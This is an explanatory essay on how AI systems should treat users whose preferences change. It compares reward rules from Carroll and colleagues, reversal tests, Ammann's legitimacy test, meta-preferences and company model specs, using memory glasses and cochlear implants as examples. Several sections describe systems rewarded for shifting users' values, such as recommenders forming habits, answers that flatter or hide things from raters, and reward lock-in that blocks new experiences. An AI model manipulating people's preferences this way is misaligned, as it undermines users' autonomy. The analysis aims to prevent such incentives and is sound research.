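S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions open to the system. Θ is the set of mental states the person could be in, and each state θ has its own reward function R_θ. T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next θ, so an action can change Helen as well as her surroundings. One θ might represent Helen when she valued remembering her friends' troubles, and another might represent her after she stopped caring.

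A θ covers more than values, because people's ratings also reflect their moods, beliefs and biases. For example, someone who clicks on a misleading headline appears to have wanted it. The model records that a person would now score the same event differently, but not why.

Each self can score a whole policy, including the steps at which the person would be a different self. Over H steps, the total that self θ expects from policy π is

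EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is the system's action.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. The natural Bob gives doing nothing a score of 10 and showing the content −100, while the believer gives doing nothing −100 and showing the content 100. Each applies his scores to every step, so the natural Bob doesn't want the content even at steps when he would be a believer.

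No policy is best by both sets of scores, which makes Bob's case normatively ambiguous. In symbols, there is no π for which

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π′) for every other policy π′ and every θ in Θ.

Deciding whether the system has influenced Bob requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The inaction baseline, π_noop, is the policy of always doing nothing. A policy π influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the selves she goes through:

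P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

Under this definition, the system has influenced Bob if he turns out differently because of it, even if nothing in its training rewarded it for changing him. A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence when every policy that scores best under it influences the person.

### Eight rules and one decision

An invented example shows how the eight rules differ. A woman has ten steps of life left. At any step, an AI system can lead her to adopt a permanent augmentation. Her earlier self scores each step of unaugmented life 5 and each step of augmented life 2. Adoption turns her into a later self, who scores each step of unaugmented life 1 and each step of augmented life 8. She is still her earlier self during the step in which she adopts the augmentation. If the system does nothing, her values stay the same.

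In the table, R(θ, t) is the score that self θ gives to step t. θ₀ is the self at the start, θₜ is the self at step t, θ_H is the self at the end, and θ* is a self the developer picked. When outcomes depend on chance, the system maximises the expected score.

| Rule | What the system maximises | Adopt at once | Never adopt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | 2 + 9 × 8 = 74 | 10 × 5 = 50 | Adopt |
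| Final reward | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | 10 × 8 = 80 | 10 × 5 = 50 | Adopt |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 5 = 50 | Refuse |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under π_noop) × R(θ, t) | 20 | 50 | Refuse |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that do not influence her | Not allowed | 50 | Refuse |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the present step only | 2 | 5 | Refuse |
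| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θ*, t) | 20 if θ* is the earlier self, 80 if the later | 50 or 10 | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single total; every self must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | 20 (earlier), 80 (later) | 50 (earlier), 10 (later) | Refuse |

### Rules that reward changing the person

Real-time reward lets the person living through each moment judge it, which seems fair, but a system can then raise its score by turning the user into someone who gives higher scores. Recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period come close to this rule, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. In the example, adoption lowers the score by three points at the first step and raises it by three at every later one, so it raises the total if at least three steps remain. Real-time reward also turns Bob into a believer whenever there are at least three steps. Carroll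 and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two selves, no randomness and an irreversible change. A system that looks far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the person's long-run average score would be higher after it than it could be without it.

A defender of real-time reward could answer that if becoming a believer is so bad, the natural Bob should score it far below −100. But the believer could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on adjusting their scores indefinitely.

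The rule also assumes that different selves' scores are on the same scale. In another of the paper's examples, a person's original self scores inaction 5 and influence 0, while her influenced self scores them 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction by five points. Over ten steps, though, inaction totals 50, while influencing her at every step but the last totals 185, because the influenced self scores everything higher. The system therefore changes her even though neither self wants it to.

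Final reward relies on hindsight, which is often better informed. But a self who disappears along the way has no say, so this rule gives an AI even more scope to influence the person than real-time reward does. It favours adoption even if only one step remains, because the new self will score it. Training on human ratings can resemble this rule. The rater reads a whole answer before judging it, so an answer can score well by flattering her or hiding something from her as she reads. A chatbot trained on a single rating at the end of each conversation would have the same incentive.

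### Rules that hold to the earlier self

Initial reward counts only her original preferences, so the system gains nothing by making her easier to please. It would have protected the first Helen's pride in remembering her friends. But it would also serve preferences that a person might be better off losing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns, although he might have come to question them without it.

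Using initial reward can even change the person it is meant to protect. Derek, adapted from Parfit's example of the poet, wants above all to write poetry, even if it makes him unhappy. He hasn't tried, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step −10. The assistant still keeps him writing, because his original self scores a poet's life so highly. The assistant isn't rewarded for changing his preferences, but the life he originally wanted changes them. Final reward would lead to a stranger plan. The assistant would keep Derek writing until the last step and then stop, so that his old ambition returns and he approves of the years he spent unhappy.

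Natural-shifts reward allows for growth by using the preferences the person would have had at each stage without the system. In the ten-step example, she would not have changed, so the result is the same as under initial reward. The rule doesn't help Derek either, since he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. It also gives a system no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have without it.

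Constrained real-time reward lets the system please the person at each moment, but only in ways that don't alter how her preferences would have developed without its influence. This protects both Bob and Derek. Helen's glasses could still help her find her keys, but not teach her anything that changed what she cared about. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that satisfies the rule is to do nothing.

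### Looking one step ahead, or asking every self

A myopic system optimizes only for the present step, so it has no incentive to change someone gradually over many steps. In the example, it compares the earlier self's score of 5 for staying the same with 2 for the first augmented step, and rejects the augmentation. If the earlier self had scored that step 6, the system would adopt the augmentation regardless of what followed. Clickbait similarly gains a click now but loses users' trust in the site later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this, but a system that plans further ahead may also learn to form habits in users because doing so increases its reward.

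It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders that choose one video at a time but predict how long the whole session will last. If developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, then under favourable conditions it ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead.

Privileged reward uses the scores of whichever self the developer thinks is right. This could be an ideal version of the person, calm and fully informed, who will never exist. The rule works well if the developer chooses the right self, but it doesn't specify how to choose. In the example, using the earlier self's scores leads to refusal, while using the later self's leads to adoption.

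ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight, is meant to avoid choosing between selves by requiring them all to agree. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every self θ expects it to be at least as good as the system doing nothing, or EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ. Among these policies, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better for one self without being worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every self agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either.

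In the ten-step example, adopting even at the last step gives the earlier self 47 rather than 50, so ParetoUD always rules out adoption. But the later self objects to inaction much more strongly than the earlier self objects to adoption. The later self rates life without adoption 10 and life with it 80, while the earlier self rates them 50 and 20. The later self's objection has no effect because each self can veto the system's actions but not its inaction.

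### How protecting preferences can lock them in

Suppose the same woman starts out augmented and can now remove the device, which would bring back her old values. Initial reward uses the scores she has at the start, which are now 8 for keeping the device and 1 for removing it. Over ten steps, keeping it earns 80 and removing it earns 10, so the system keeps her augmented.

Suppose the device breaks after four steps and her old values return. By those values, the six remaining steps are worth 30 without the device and 12 with it. A system trained on her initial scores counts them as 6 and 48, so it tries to get her to wear the device again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Regularly asking her again may not prevent it, because whenever she is wearing the device, she will say she wants to keep it.

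Initial reward therefore does not inherently favor life without a device, because what it protects depends on when the company records the user's preferences. If the company had recorded Helen's on the day she bought the glasses, the system would have protected her old way of remembering. If it had recorded them two years later, the system would have protected her reliance on the glasses.

A system might also try to prevent experiences that could change someone's mind. The paper describes a hypothetical cooperative cooking game in which a player comes to like whatever job she does. At first, she likes only delivering plates. A robot that serves this initial preference has a reason to stop her from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would raise the score, because she might come to like doing it.

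### The same numbers with different stories

Suppose the unspecified augmentation in the ten-step example is learning to read. Before he learns, a boy scores a life of games 5 and a life with books 2. Once he can read well, he scores them 1 and 8. Most people would want him to learn. An AI using real-time or final reward would teach him, while one using initial, natural-shifts, constrained or myopic reward, or ParetoUD, would leave him illiterate.

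Suppose a woman scores a sober life 5 and a life on an addictive drug 2. Once addicted, she scores them 1 and 8. Most people would want the system to leave her alone, but real-time and final reward favour getting her addicted. The rules that gave the wrong result in the boy's case would have the system leave her alone.

The numbers are the same in both stories, so a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the stories alike. Privileged reward can give the answer most people want in both, but only if the developer picks the reader's scores in one story and the sober woman's in the other. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, whose scores are the same as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges.

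The example leaves out some differences between the stories. The drug damages the woman's health, and reading opens up other things the boy can do. A fuller model could include these facts, but its scores would still come from people's ratings, and an addicted woman may rate her health low. Someone would have to decide that her health matters more than she now thinks. People disagree about the same kind of judgment in the dispute over implants. Some compare growing up with an implant to learning to read, while others deny that hearing has that kind of value.

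### What counts as doing nothing?

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on what would have happened if the system had done nothing. In the example, the woman's values would then have stayed the same, while Helen's would have changed even without her glasses.

Suppose the woman would have acquired her later values by the sixth step even without the system, because everyone she knew was using the device. Natural-shifts reward then uses the earlier self's scores for the first five steps and the later self's for the last five. Never adopting earns 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, adopting at once earns 5 × 2 + 5 × 8 = 50, and waiting until the sixth step earns 5 × 5 + 5 × 8 = 65. The rule previously favoured never adopting, but it now favours adopting at the sixth step because the forecast about her friends is different. If a company had sold her friends their devices,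 it would have helped to create the baseline that justifies selling her one.

Sometimes no option clearly counts as doing nothing. A social media site, for example, has to show posts in some order. Researchers who study the influence of these feeds have used newest-first order, random order, other recommenders and no platform at all as baselines, and each gives a different measure of influence. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, and they think developers should be especially careful about influence when the baseline is unclear.

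The problem is most serious for a deaf infant. Doing nothing shapes her values as surely as surgery would, because she would miss the sensitive period for learning to process sound.

She also has no initial preferences about hearing for a system to serve. Natural-shifts reward would use the preferences of the adult she would become without intervention. If "without intervention" means without surgery, that adult is deaf and has no implant. But if it means the ordinary course of events, then in a clinic where nearly every eligible baby gets an implant, that adult has one. The choice of default therefore determines whose preferences count, and the model provides no basis for choosing between the two.

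A company is responsible for what its glasses do to Helen but not for her ageing, and the baseline still helps to separate the two. That is a good reason to measure influence against inaction, but it doesn't show that the values she would have had without the glasses are better.

### Is a preference for inaction a bias?

People often favour the way things are for no good reason. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable power than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of those with reliable power preferred what they had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable power, 58 per cent preferred what they had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's service.

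The philosophers proposed a test for this bias, which is to ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is best. Few levels are better than those just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

Helen's friend Ruth thinks it would be bad to rely more on machines to remember her friends, but she already keeps their birthdays in her phone. If she wouldn't delete those either, then under the test she has to explain why her present degree of reliance happens to be right.

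Bostrom and Ord wrote about raising human intelligence, and they considered four ways to defend the present level.

- Evolution may have set it well. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but people no longer live as their ancestors did, and evolution favours having descendants rather than living well.
- Changing may cost too much. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better. But the costs of switching come once, while the benefits last.
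- The change may carry unknown risks. It may also bring unknown benefits, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour staying put.
- A great enough change might replace the person rather than benefit her. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them. They accept that very large changes to adults are more problematic.

Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test. In their scenario, poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison clears, and everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this. If the higher intelligence is good in that case, using the therapy without the poison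 would presumably have been good too.

Helen's story can take the same form. Her memory fails and the glasses make up for it. Suppose a drug then restores her memory, so that with the glasses she remembers more about people than she ever did before. Few people would tell her to refuse the drug or give up the glasses just to return to her old level. By the same reasoning, Ruth, whose memory is fine, has a reason to buy a pair.

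This reasoning is less convincing when the change affects values. By the time the drug arrives, two years with the glasses have changed what Helen thinks about remembering her friends, so her answer comes from the later self. Bostrom and Ord considered whether people in the poison story might have got used to the therapy and thought this too minor to matter, but in Helen's case the question is how using the glasses changed her values.

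The tests are meant to find mistakes in judging whether consequences are good, which requires a fixed standard. Bostrom and Ord do not count every attachment to the status quo as a mistake. In another experiment, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent kept their gift when offered a swap. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may just have grown fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. Ruth's attachment to remembering her friends unaided could likewise be something she values.

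The original test also applies only to things that vary by degree, such as how much a person relies on her phone. The difference between growing up among signers and growing up among speakers is not one of degree. Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of answering it. Even so, the test is a useful check on a developer who assumes that inaction is safe, because it requires a reason for keeping things as they are. Ruth can give one, but the fact that a setting is the default is not a reason to keep it.

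### What later work has added

The assumption that preferences are fixed persists despite criticism. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences "constantly drift" and that the method, at best, compresses them into a single scoring function. Later work has proposed alternatives.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) adopts much of the model but rejects the retreat to inaction. Because people form preferences by using things and dealing with one another, Kanwal and Tran think a system can't avoid influencing its users and should keep that influence within limits. They also divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. This division helps with the case of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food and later asked for some. She may not have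 become a different self, since a short-term want can conflict with a goal she still has.

They argue that ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing. That prediction is fair, but part of their explanation is wrong. They write that inaction leaves a person's preferences unchanged, but in the original model, preferences can change even when the system does nothing. Inaction passes the test of unambiguous desirability because the test compares it with itself. Another option can still be better, as in Taylor's case.

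One of their five proposed limits puts a number on influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have at step t with the system and those she would have under a chosen baseline. The developer sets two limits, δ and B, and requires that

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but they define Δ(t) as how far her preferences are from the baseline, not how far they moved during that step. A gradual change would therefore break the limit if it took her preferences more than δ from the baseline, while a sudden change that stayed within δ would not.

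Kanwal and Tran more usefully suggest that the baseline need not be inaction. For teaching software it could be a human tutor, so that the software would not count as a bad influence merely because pupils came to enjoy books. They also point out that where someone's preferences already reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, a baseline of no intervention can preserve the harm. For the deaf infant, one could compare an implant with a childhood of well-taught signing rather than with nothing. But choosing that comparison requires a view of what a good childhood needs, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework leaves such choices open.

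Sometimes it isn't clear whether a person's values have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examined moral judgements that people gave over several sessions. Some participants relied on fewer features of each case in the later sessions. Their answers shifted, perhaps because they were taking less into account, in which case a developer might do better to use the earlier answers. The latest judgement is not always the most considered, which counts against final reward even where no AI system has influenced anyone.

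*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose values drift, spread between people and differ across generations. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with people's social ties, the differences among them and changes in their surroundings. A system that held firmly to past values could miss a real change, while one that updated quickly could follow preferences it had just helped to create. If most of Helen's circle come to like the glasses, a system that updates quickly from the group will soon treat Ruth's preferences as out of date.

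## What would make a change of values legitimate?

A boy who learns to read and a woman who becomes addicted to a drug can have identical scores, so a rule based only on people's scores can't distinguish them, but how each change came about might. A change of values is legitimate if it came about in a way that gives the new values authority, so that other people and AI systems have good reason to act on them. Researchers have proposed several tests of legitimacy, all of which require first establishing that a person's values have changed.

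### Has anything changed?

*Moral Change or Noise?* shows how difficult this can be. The researchers asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices, and people could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six choices came up twice in every session, with the facts reordered so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

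When given the same choice again, these people changed their answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. The researchers also used each person's answers to estimate how much weight she gave each fact in each session. The estimates agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were.

The researchers then sorted people by how steady their answers and their weights were. They found 147 people steady on both measures and 153 unsteady on both. Another 49 had steady answers but shifting weights, and 55 had steady weights but shifting answers. The researchers split each measure at the median, so about half the group had to count as unsteady on each, however steady everyone was. The group sizes therefore don't show how common a real change of mind is.

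AI models that were each trained on one person's answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points. In three of four tests, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse the more choices people had made since the training data ended.

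These figures don't explain why anyone changed. The people who came to rely on fewer facts may have been tired, or they may have worked out with practice what they thought mattered, in which case their later answers are the better guide. People who kept shifting their weights may have been inattentive, or may have judged each case on its merits. The researchers conclude that a record of choices isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and that developers also need to ask people for their reasons.

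Repeating a question on the same day can at least help to separate slips from changes. Suppose Helen gives the answer that fits her views 90 per cent of the time and slips the other 10 per cent. Two answers given on one afternoon will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of the time, although her views are the same. Now suppose that answers given two years apart differ 40 per cent of the time. If *c* is the share of questions on which she has really changed sides, then

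0.18(1 − *c*) + 0.82*c* = 0.40,

which makes *c* about 0.34. She has changed her mind on roughly a third of the questions. Her glasses could work this out from a few dozen questions, but the result wouldn't show whether they had caused the change or whether she had good reasons for it.

### Who was steering?

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem* (2023) that alignment has to avoid two dangers. AI systems may change people's values illegitimately, or they may prevent legitimate changes. A system that holds Helen to the preferences she had when she bought her glasses avoids the first danger but not the second.

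Ammann's test for a legitimate change of values is how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it. The test doesn't depend on which values result, much as an election can be fair whoever wins. She illustrates it with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommender system keeps supplying them, and becomes obsessed. By this test, Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

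Helen's case is closest to Finley's. She chose the glasses and could have taken them off at any time, but she bought them to stop forgetting names and never set out to care less about remembering. Her change would have looked more like Daniel's if she had noticed after six months how her values were changing and decided to continue. Her freedom to stop also protected her less than it seems to, because the more she came to like the glasses, the less she wanted to take them off. By the time her values had changed most, she had no wish to stop.

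The test can't guide the parents of a deaf baby, because no baby directs the formation of her first values. If that made values illegitimate, everyone's first values would be, whether they grew up speaking or signing. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and planned to examine it against cases from parenting and education. One could extend it by asking parents to give their daughter more control as she grows up, which is good advice about raising her. But they have to decide about surgery before she can control anything.

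Ammann's test also relies on a view of what is good for people, since it treats directing one's own life as especially important. Someone who finds religious faith in a single afternoon may value the experience because she did not direct it. A person can also sensibly agree to a change she can't stop halfway, as the adults who chose implants did.

### Preferences about changing

Another approach is to ask people how they are willing to change. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people can have wants about their own wants. An addict may crave a drug and wish he didn't. People can also have preferences about what they will want in the future. Kanwal and Tran credit Matija Franklin and colleagues (2022) with bringing this idea into AI alignment under the name *meta-preferences*.

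This can distinguish the boy from the addicted woman even if their scores are the same. He may want to become someone who enjoys books, whereas she doesn't want to become someone who needs a drug. But it doesn't work if the boy wants never to enjoy books, because most people would still teach him to read.

Under this approach, Helen could have said when she bought the glasses that she didn't mind getting lazy about names but wanted a warning if she started asking less often about friends' sick parents. The glasses could count how often she asked. A rule like this lets her change in ways she accepts without holding her to everything she wanted at fifty.

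However, she would have had to foresee which change to worry about, and she could later change her mind about the warning too. Suppose she originally wanted the warning to continue but turns it off after eighteen months because she finds it preachy. If we ask which of these preferences she would rather follow, her earlier and later selves could disagree about that as well. The young Russian in Parfit's story avoided this by giving his wife the power to refuse him. Helen could likewise ask Ruth to keep the setting for her, but Ruth would then have to judge for herself when to give in.

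The method lets each user supply her own rule for how she may change. This looks neutral, but it gives the same protection to a person whose upbringing taught her never to question her beliefs. An AI system that followed her wishes would help keep doubts away from her. A baby has no preferences about how she changes, so her parents could supply only their own.

### What a wiser version would want

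Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The system would predict how people's wishes would change with these improvements and act where the predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but it can also be applied to one person.

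Extrapolation works best when someone is missing a fact. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B serves what he wanted, and he would agree as soon as someone explained. Helen's glasses could use a short extrapolation of this kind. If an old friend has stopped confiding in her because he dislikes talking to a device, the earlier and later Helen might both want to know, and might then take the glasses off when they see him.

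But most of their disagreement doesn't depend on a missing fact. Both know the glasses do the remembering, and they disagree about whether friendship requires Helen to do it herself. After years of calm thought, the earlier Helen might conclude that her pride was vanity, or the later Helen might conclude that she gave up something important. They might also never agree. Nobody knows how to run this forecast, and the result could depend on which Helen it starts from.

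The baby has much less to start from. She can't have informed wishes about hearing until she has a language and things she cares about, and she gets these from the upbringing her parents are trying to choose. As with substituted judgement, her parents can use the method to justify giving her a full language, but not to choose between an implant and signing, unless the adults she could become would agree on that too.

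The designer has to make choices that affect the answer. "Knew more" could mean having read accurate accounts of both lives or having lived both, although nobody can grow up twice. The designer also has to decide how long the imagined person should think, and how much she can change before she is no longer a version of Helen.

### Rules for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should be aligned with standards that suit its role in society, rather than with a person's preferences. They think everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

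Human roles already work partly this way. A literature teacher may try to change what her pupils enjoy, and people mostly approve, but a pharmacist who tried to give customers a taste for sedatives would lose her licence. People can make both judgements without predicting how contented the pupils or customers will be. The roles therefore explain why people respond differently to the boy and the addicted woman, which a comparison of scores could not.

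If Helen's glasses are a memory aid, a reasonable standard is that they should help her with what she set out to remember and leave her friendships to her. Steering her towards cheerful topics would break that standard, even if she came to prefer those topics. The standard is less useful for judging her gradual loss of interest in remembering, which could happen even if the glasses did only their job. Roles also blur in a general assistant, which may act as a secretary, a tutor and a confidant in the same hour. A tutor may reasonably challenge Helen's tastes while a secretary shouldn't, and she may not notice when the assistant switches between these roles.

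For a deaf baby, the approach would set duties for the clinic, such as explaining both upbringings and checking that she has a language by a certain age. These duties could protect her under either upbringing, but they would not tell her parents which to choose. Their quality would depend on who negotiated them. The speech programmes that required parents not to sign were following a professional standard that many specialists and parents accepted, but deaf adults would have objected if they had been included in the agreement. A baby can't negotiate, so others must decide which of her future interests to defend, and that requires some view of a good childhood.

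### Five limits at once

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas. Their system would try to improve a person's wellbeing while staying within five limits on how it may change her. One limit, on influence, keeps her preferences close to those she would have under a chosen baseline.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers of her preferences, from passing wants to lasting values. If D(t) measures how strongly the layers disagree about what she should do at step t, the system must keep

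Σₜ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε,

where ε is the most conflict allowed in total and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later conflict counts. *Epistemic integrity* concerns the factual beliefs that shape her preferences. The expected error in each belief must not grow from one step to the next:

E[error(t + 1)] ≤ error(t).

*Reflective endorsement* normally means approving of one's own values after informed, unpressured thought. Kanwal and Tran use a narrower version, which limits how much the person, at the end of the period, would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. When a system is unsure what the person wants, *empowerment* requires it to preserve her options instead of committing her to its best guess.

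| Limit | A baby considered for an implant | Helen after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | She has hardly any layers to compare, and could grow up at ease with herself either way | Met: her habits fit her values again, because she gave up the old value |
| Reflective endorsement | Probably met by either upbringing | Met: the later Helen is glad |
| Bounded influence | Depends on which childhood is the baseline | Depends on how far she may move and how she would have aged without the glasses |
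| Epistemic integrity | Useful mainly for checking her parents' beliefs | Met if the glasses' records count as her knowledge, perhaps not if only her own memory counts |
| Empowerment | Favours an implant with early signing | Favours settings that keep her in practice |

The first two limits give the earlier Helen little protection. A system can reduce the conflict between what she does and what she values by changing her behaviour or by weakening the value. Kanwal and Tran prefer changing the behaviour, and suggest that a person who takes on more work to support her family should revise the work if it undermines her commitment to them. But their formula measures only the amount of conflict, so she would meet the limit just as well by caring less about her family. Reflective endorsement does not correct this, because the self who judges the change has already stopped caring.

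The limit on factual errors is more useful because applying it doesn't require anyone to decide which values are right. It would stop the glasses from letting Helen falsely believe that her friends like being recognised by a device. But Kanwal and Tran explicitly exclude moral disagreements from this limit. A perfectly informed Helen could still change her mind about friendship.

Empowerment comes closest to being a practical guide in both cases. It has the same difficulty as a child's right to an open future, since preserving options means deciding which ones matter. Helen could keep up her memory for names, her skill at reading maps and her schoolgirl French, but probably not all of them.

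Kanwal and Tran call their limits meta-preferences, although they chose all five themselves and would apply them to everyone. They acknowledge that other sets are possible. A user who wanted to be transformed quickly, like someone who decides to find out what being a vampire is like, might find the limit on influence frustrating. They also suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence, which seems right. A program that recommends one film needs less scrutiny than glasses that Helen wears all day.

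### What the companies' rules cover

Developers can't wait for a settled theory, and two of the largest have published rules on how their models may influence people. OpenAI announced the latest version of its rules, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. It describes how the company wants its models to behave and now has five main values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

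A new passage in OpenAI's Model Spec, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), deals with what users would want on reflection. A model should consider how a user might respond if she had more information or a chance to think, and not only what she seems to want at that moment. If she is about to send an angry email, it can mention that she may regret it. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" would risk paternalism, so it must not treat its prediction of her decision as her actual decision.

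This rules out acting on an extrapolated wish without asking. The glasses could ask Helen whether she still wants to practise names, but they couldn't turn the practice off just because they predicted she would come to approve. The rule works well for a single decision but less well for a gradual change, because Helen may agree to each small step even if she would once have refused the overall change.

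The new Model Spec also covers memories of earlier conversations, which models should use to understand what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America. Mowshowitz adds that models should not generalise too far from a user's history or let it override the details of her request. This is sensible for most requests. If Helen now wants every name at once, a remark she made two years ago shouldn't get in the way. But it favours a user's later self over her earlier one whenever they disagree, unless she has asked to be bound by her earlier wishes.

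In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) committed not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people at scale or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves these firmest principles unchanged. They are aimed mainly at misuse such as propaganda campaigns, and Helen's glasses had no such purpose.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its general-access models. It says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and it treats Claude's discomfort about disclosing an influence as a warning sign. Claude also should not serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who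 wants working code need not learn to program. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also help them find support elsewhere.

The distinction between good and bad reliance is useful, but it doesn't resolve Helen's case. When she bought the glasses, she would have rejected her present reliance on reflection, but now she would endorse it. Neither the distinction nor OpenAI's passage on reflection settles whether a user's earlier or later reflection counts once their values have changed.

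If hearing parents asked a chatbot about implants for their deaf baby, OpenAI's rules on agency would favour explaining fully what it is like to grow up with or without one, and introducing the parents to people who have done each. The rules also require care towards others affected by the decision, including the baby. They could improve the advice the parents get, but they don't specify which of the adults she might become should guide it.

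Written rules don't guarantee a model's behaviour either. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

### Safeguards from the implant dispute

People can improve how they decide even when no test can identify the right values. The dispute over implants suggests four safeguards. None makes a change legitimate by itself, and all have drawbacks.

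Advice from people on both sides of the change would help most before the decision. Parents could meet deaf adults who sign, adults who use implants and, if possible, adults who gave theirs up. Helen could talk to long-term wearers of the glasses and to someone who returned a pair. Each adviser is likely to be attached to the life she has, but several together can describe what a brochure leaves out, such as how tiring it is to listen through an implant all day.

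The meetings take time, though, and a deaf baby's parents have only months. They are also hard on Deaf adults, who may have to defend their lives to one anxious couple after another. People who gave up an implant can be hard to find. Parents who meet one satisfied user and one who stopped may think the two outcomes are equally likely, when far more children keep using the device than give it up. Clinics should give the rates along with the stories. For a new AI product, nobody can report on twenty years of use, and the maker may choose or pay the advisers.

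Adopting a technology in stages lets people stop before a change goes too far. Parents can begin with signing and hearing aids, or implant one ear and leave the other for a later treatment. But a child who waits loses part of the sensitive period for sound, and a child with one implant may find it harder to tell where sounds come from or to follow speech in a noisy room. A long trial period meant to protect children would therefore harm some of them.

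Staging is much easier for Helen, since she can limit the glasses to large parties for the first six months. But being able to return a device doesn't make a change of values reversible. It would also help if she wrote a letter on the day she bought them, describing what she would be sorry to lose, and agreed to reread it every six months. The letter would remind her of her earlier values without binding her to them. She might find it irritating or feel guilty about ignoring it, and if the company kept it, the company would have a very private account of what she cares about.

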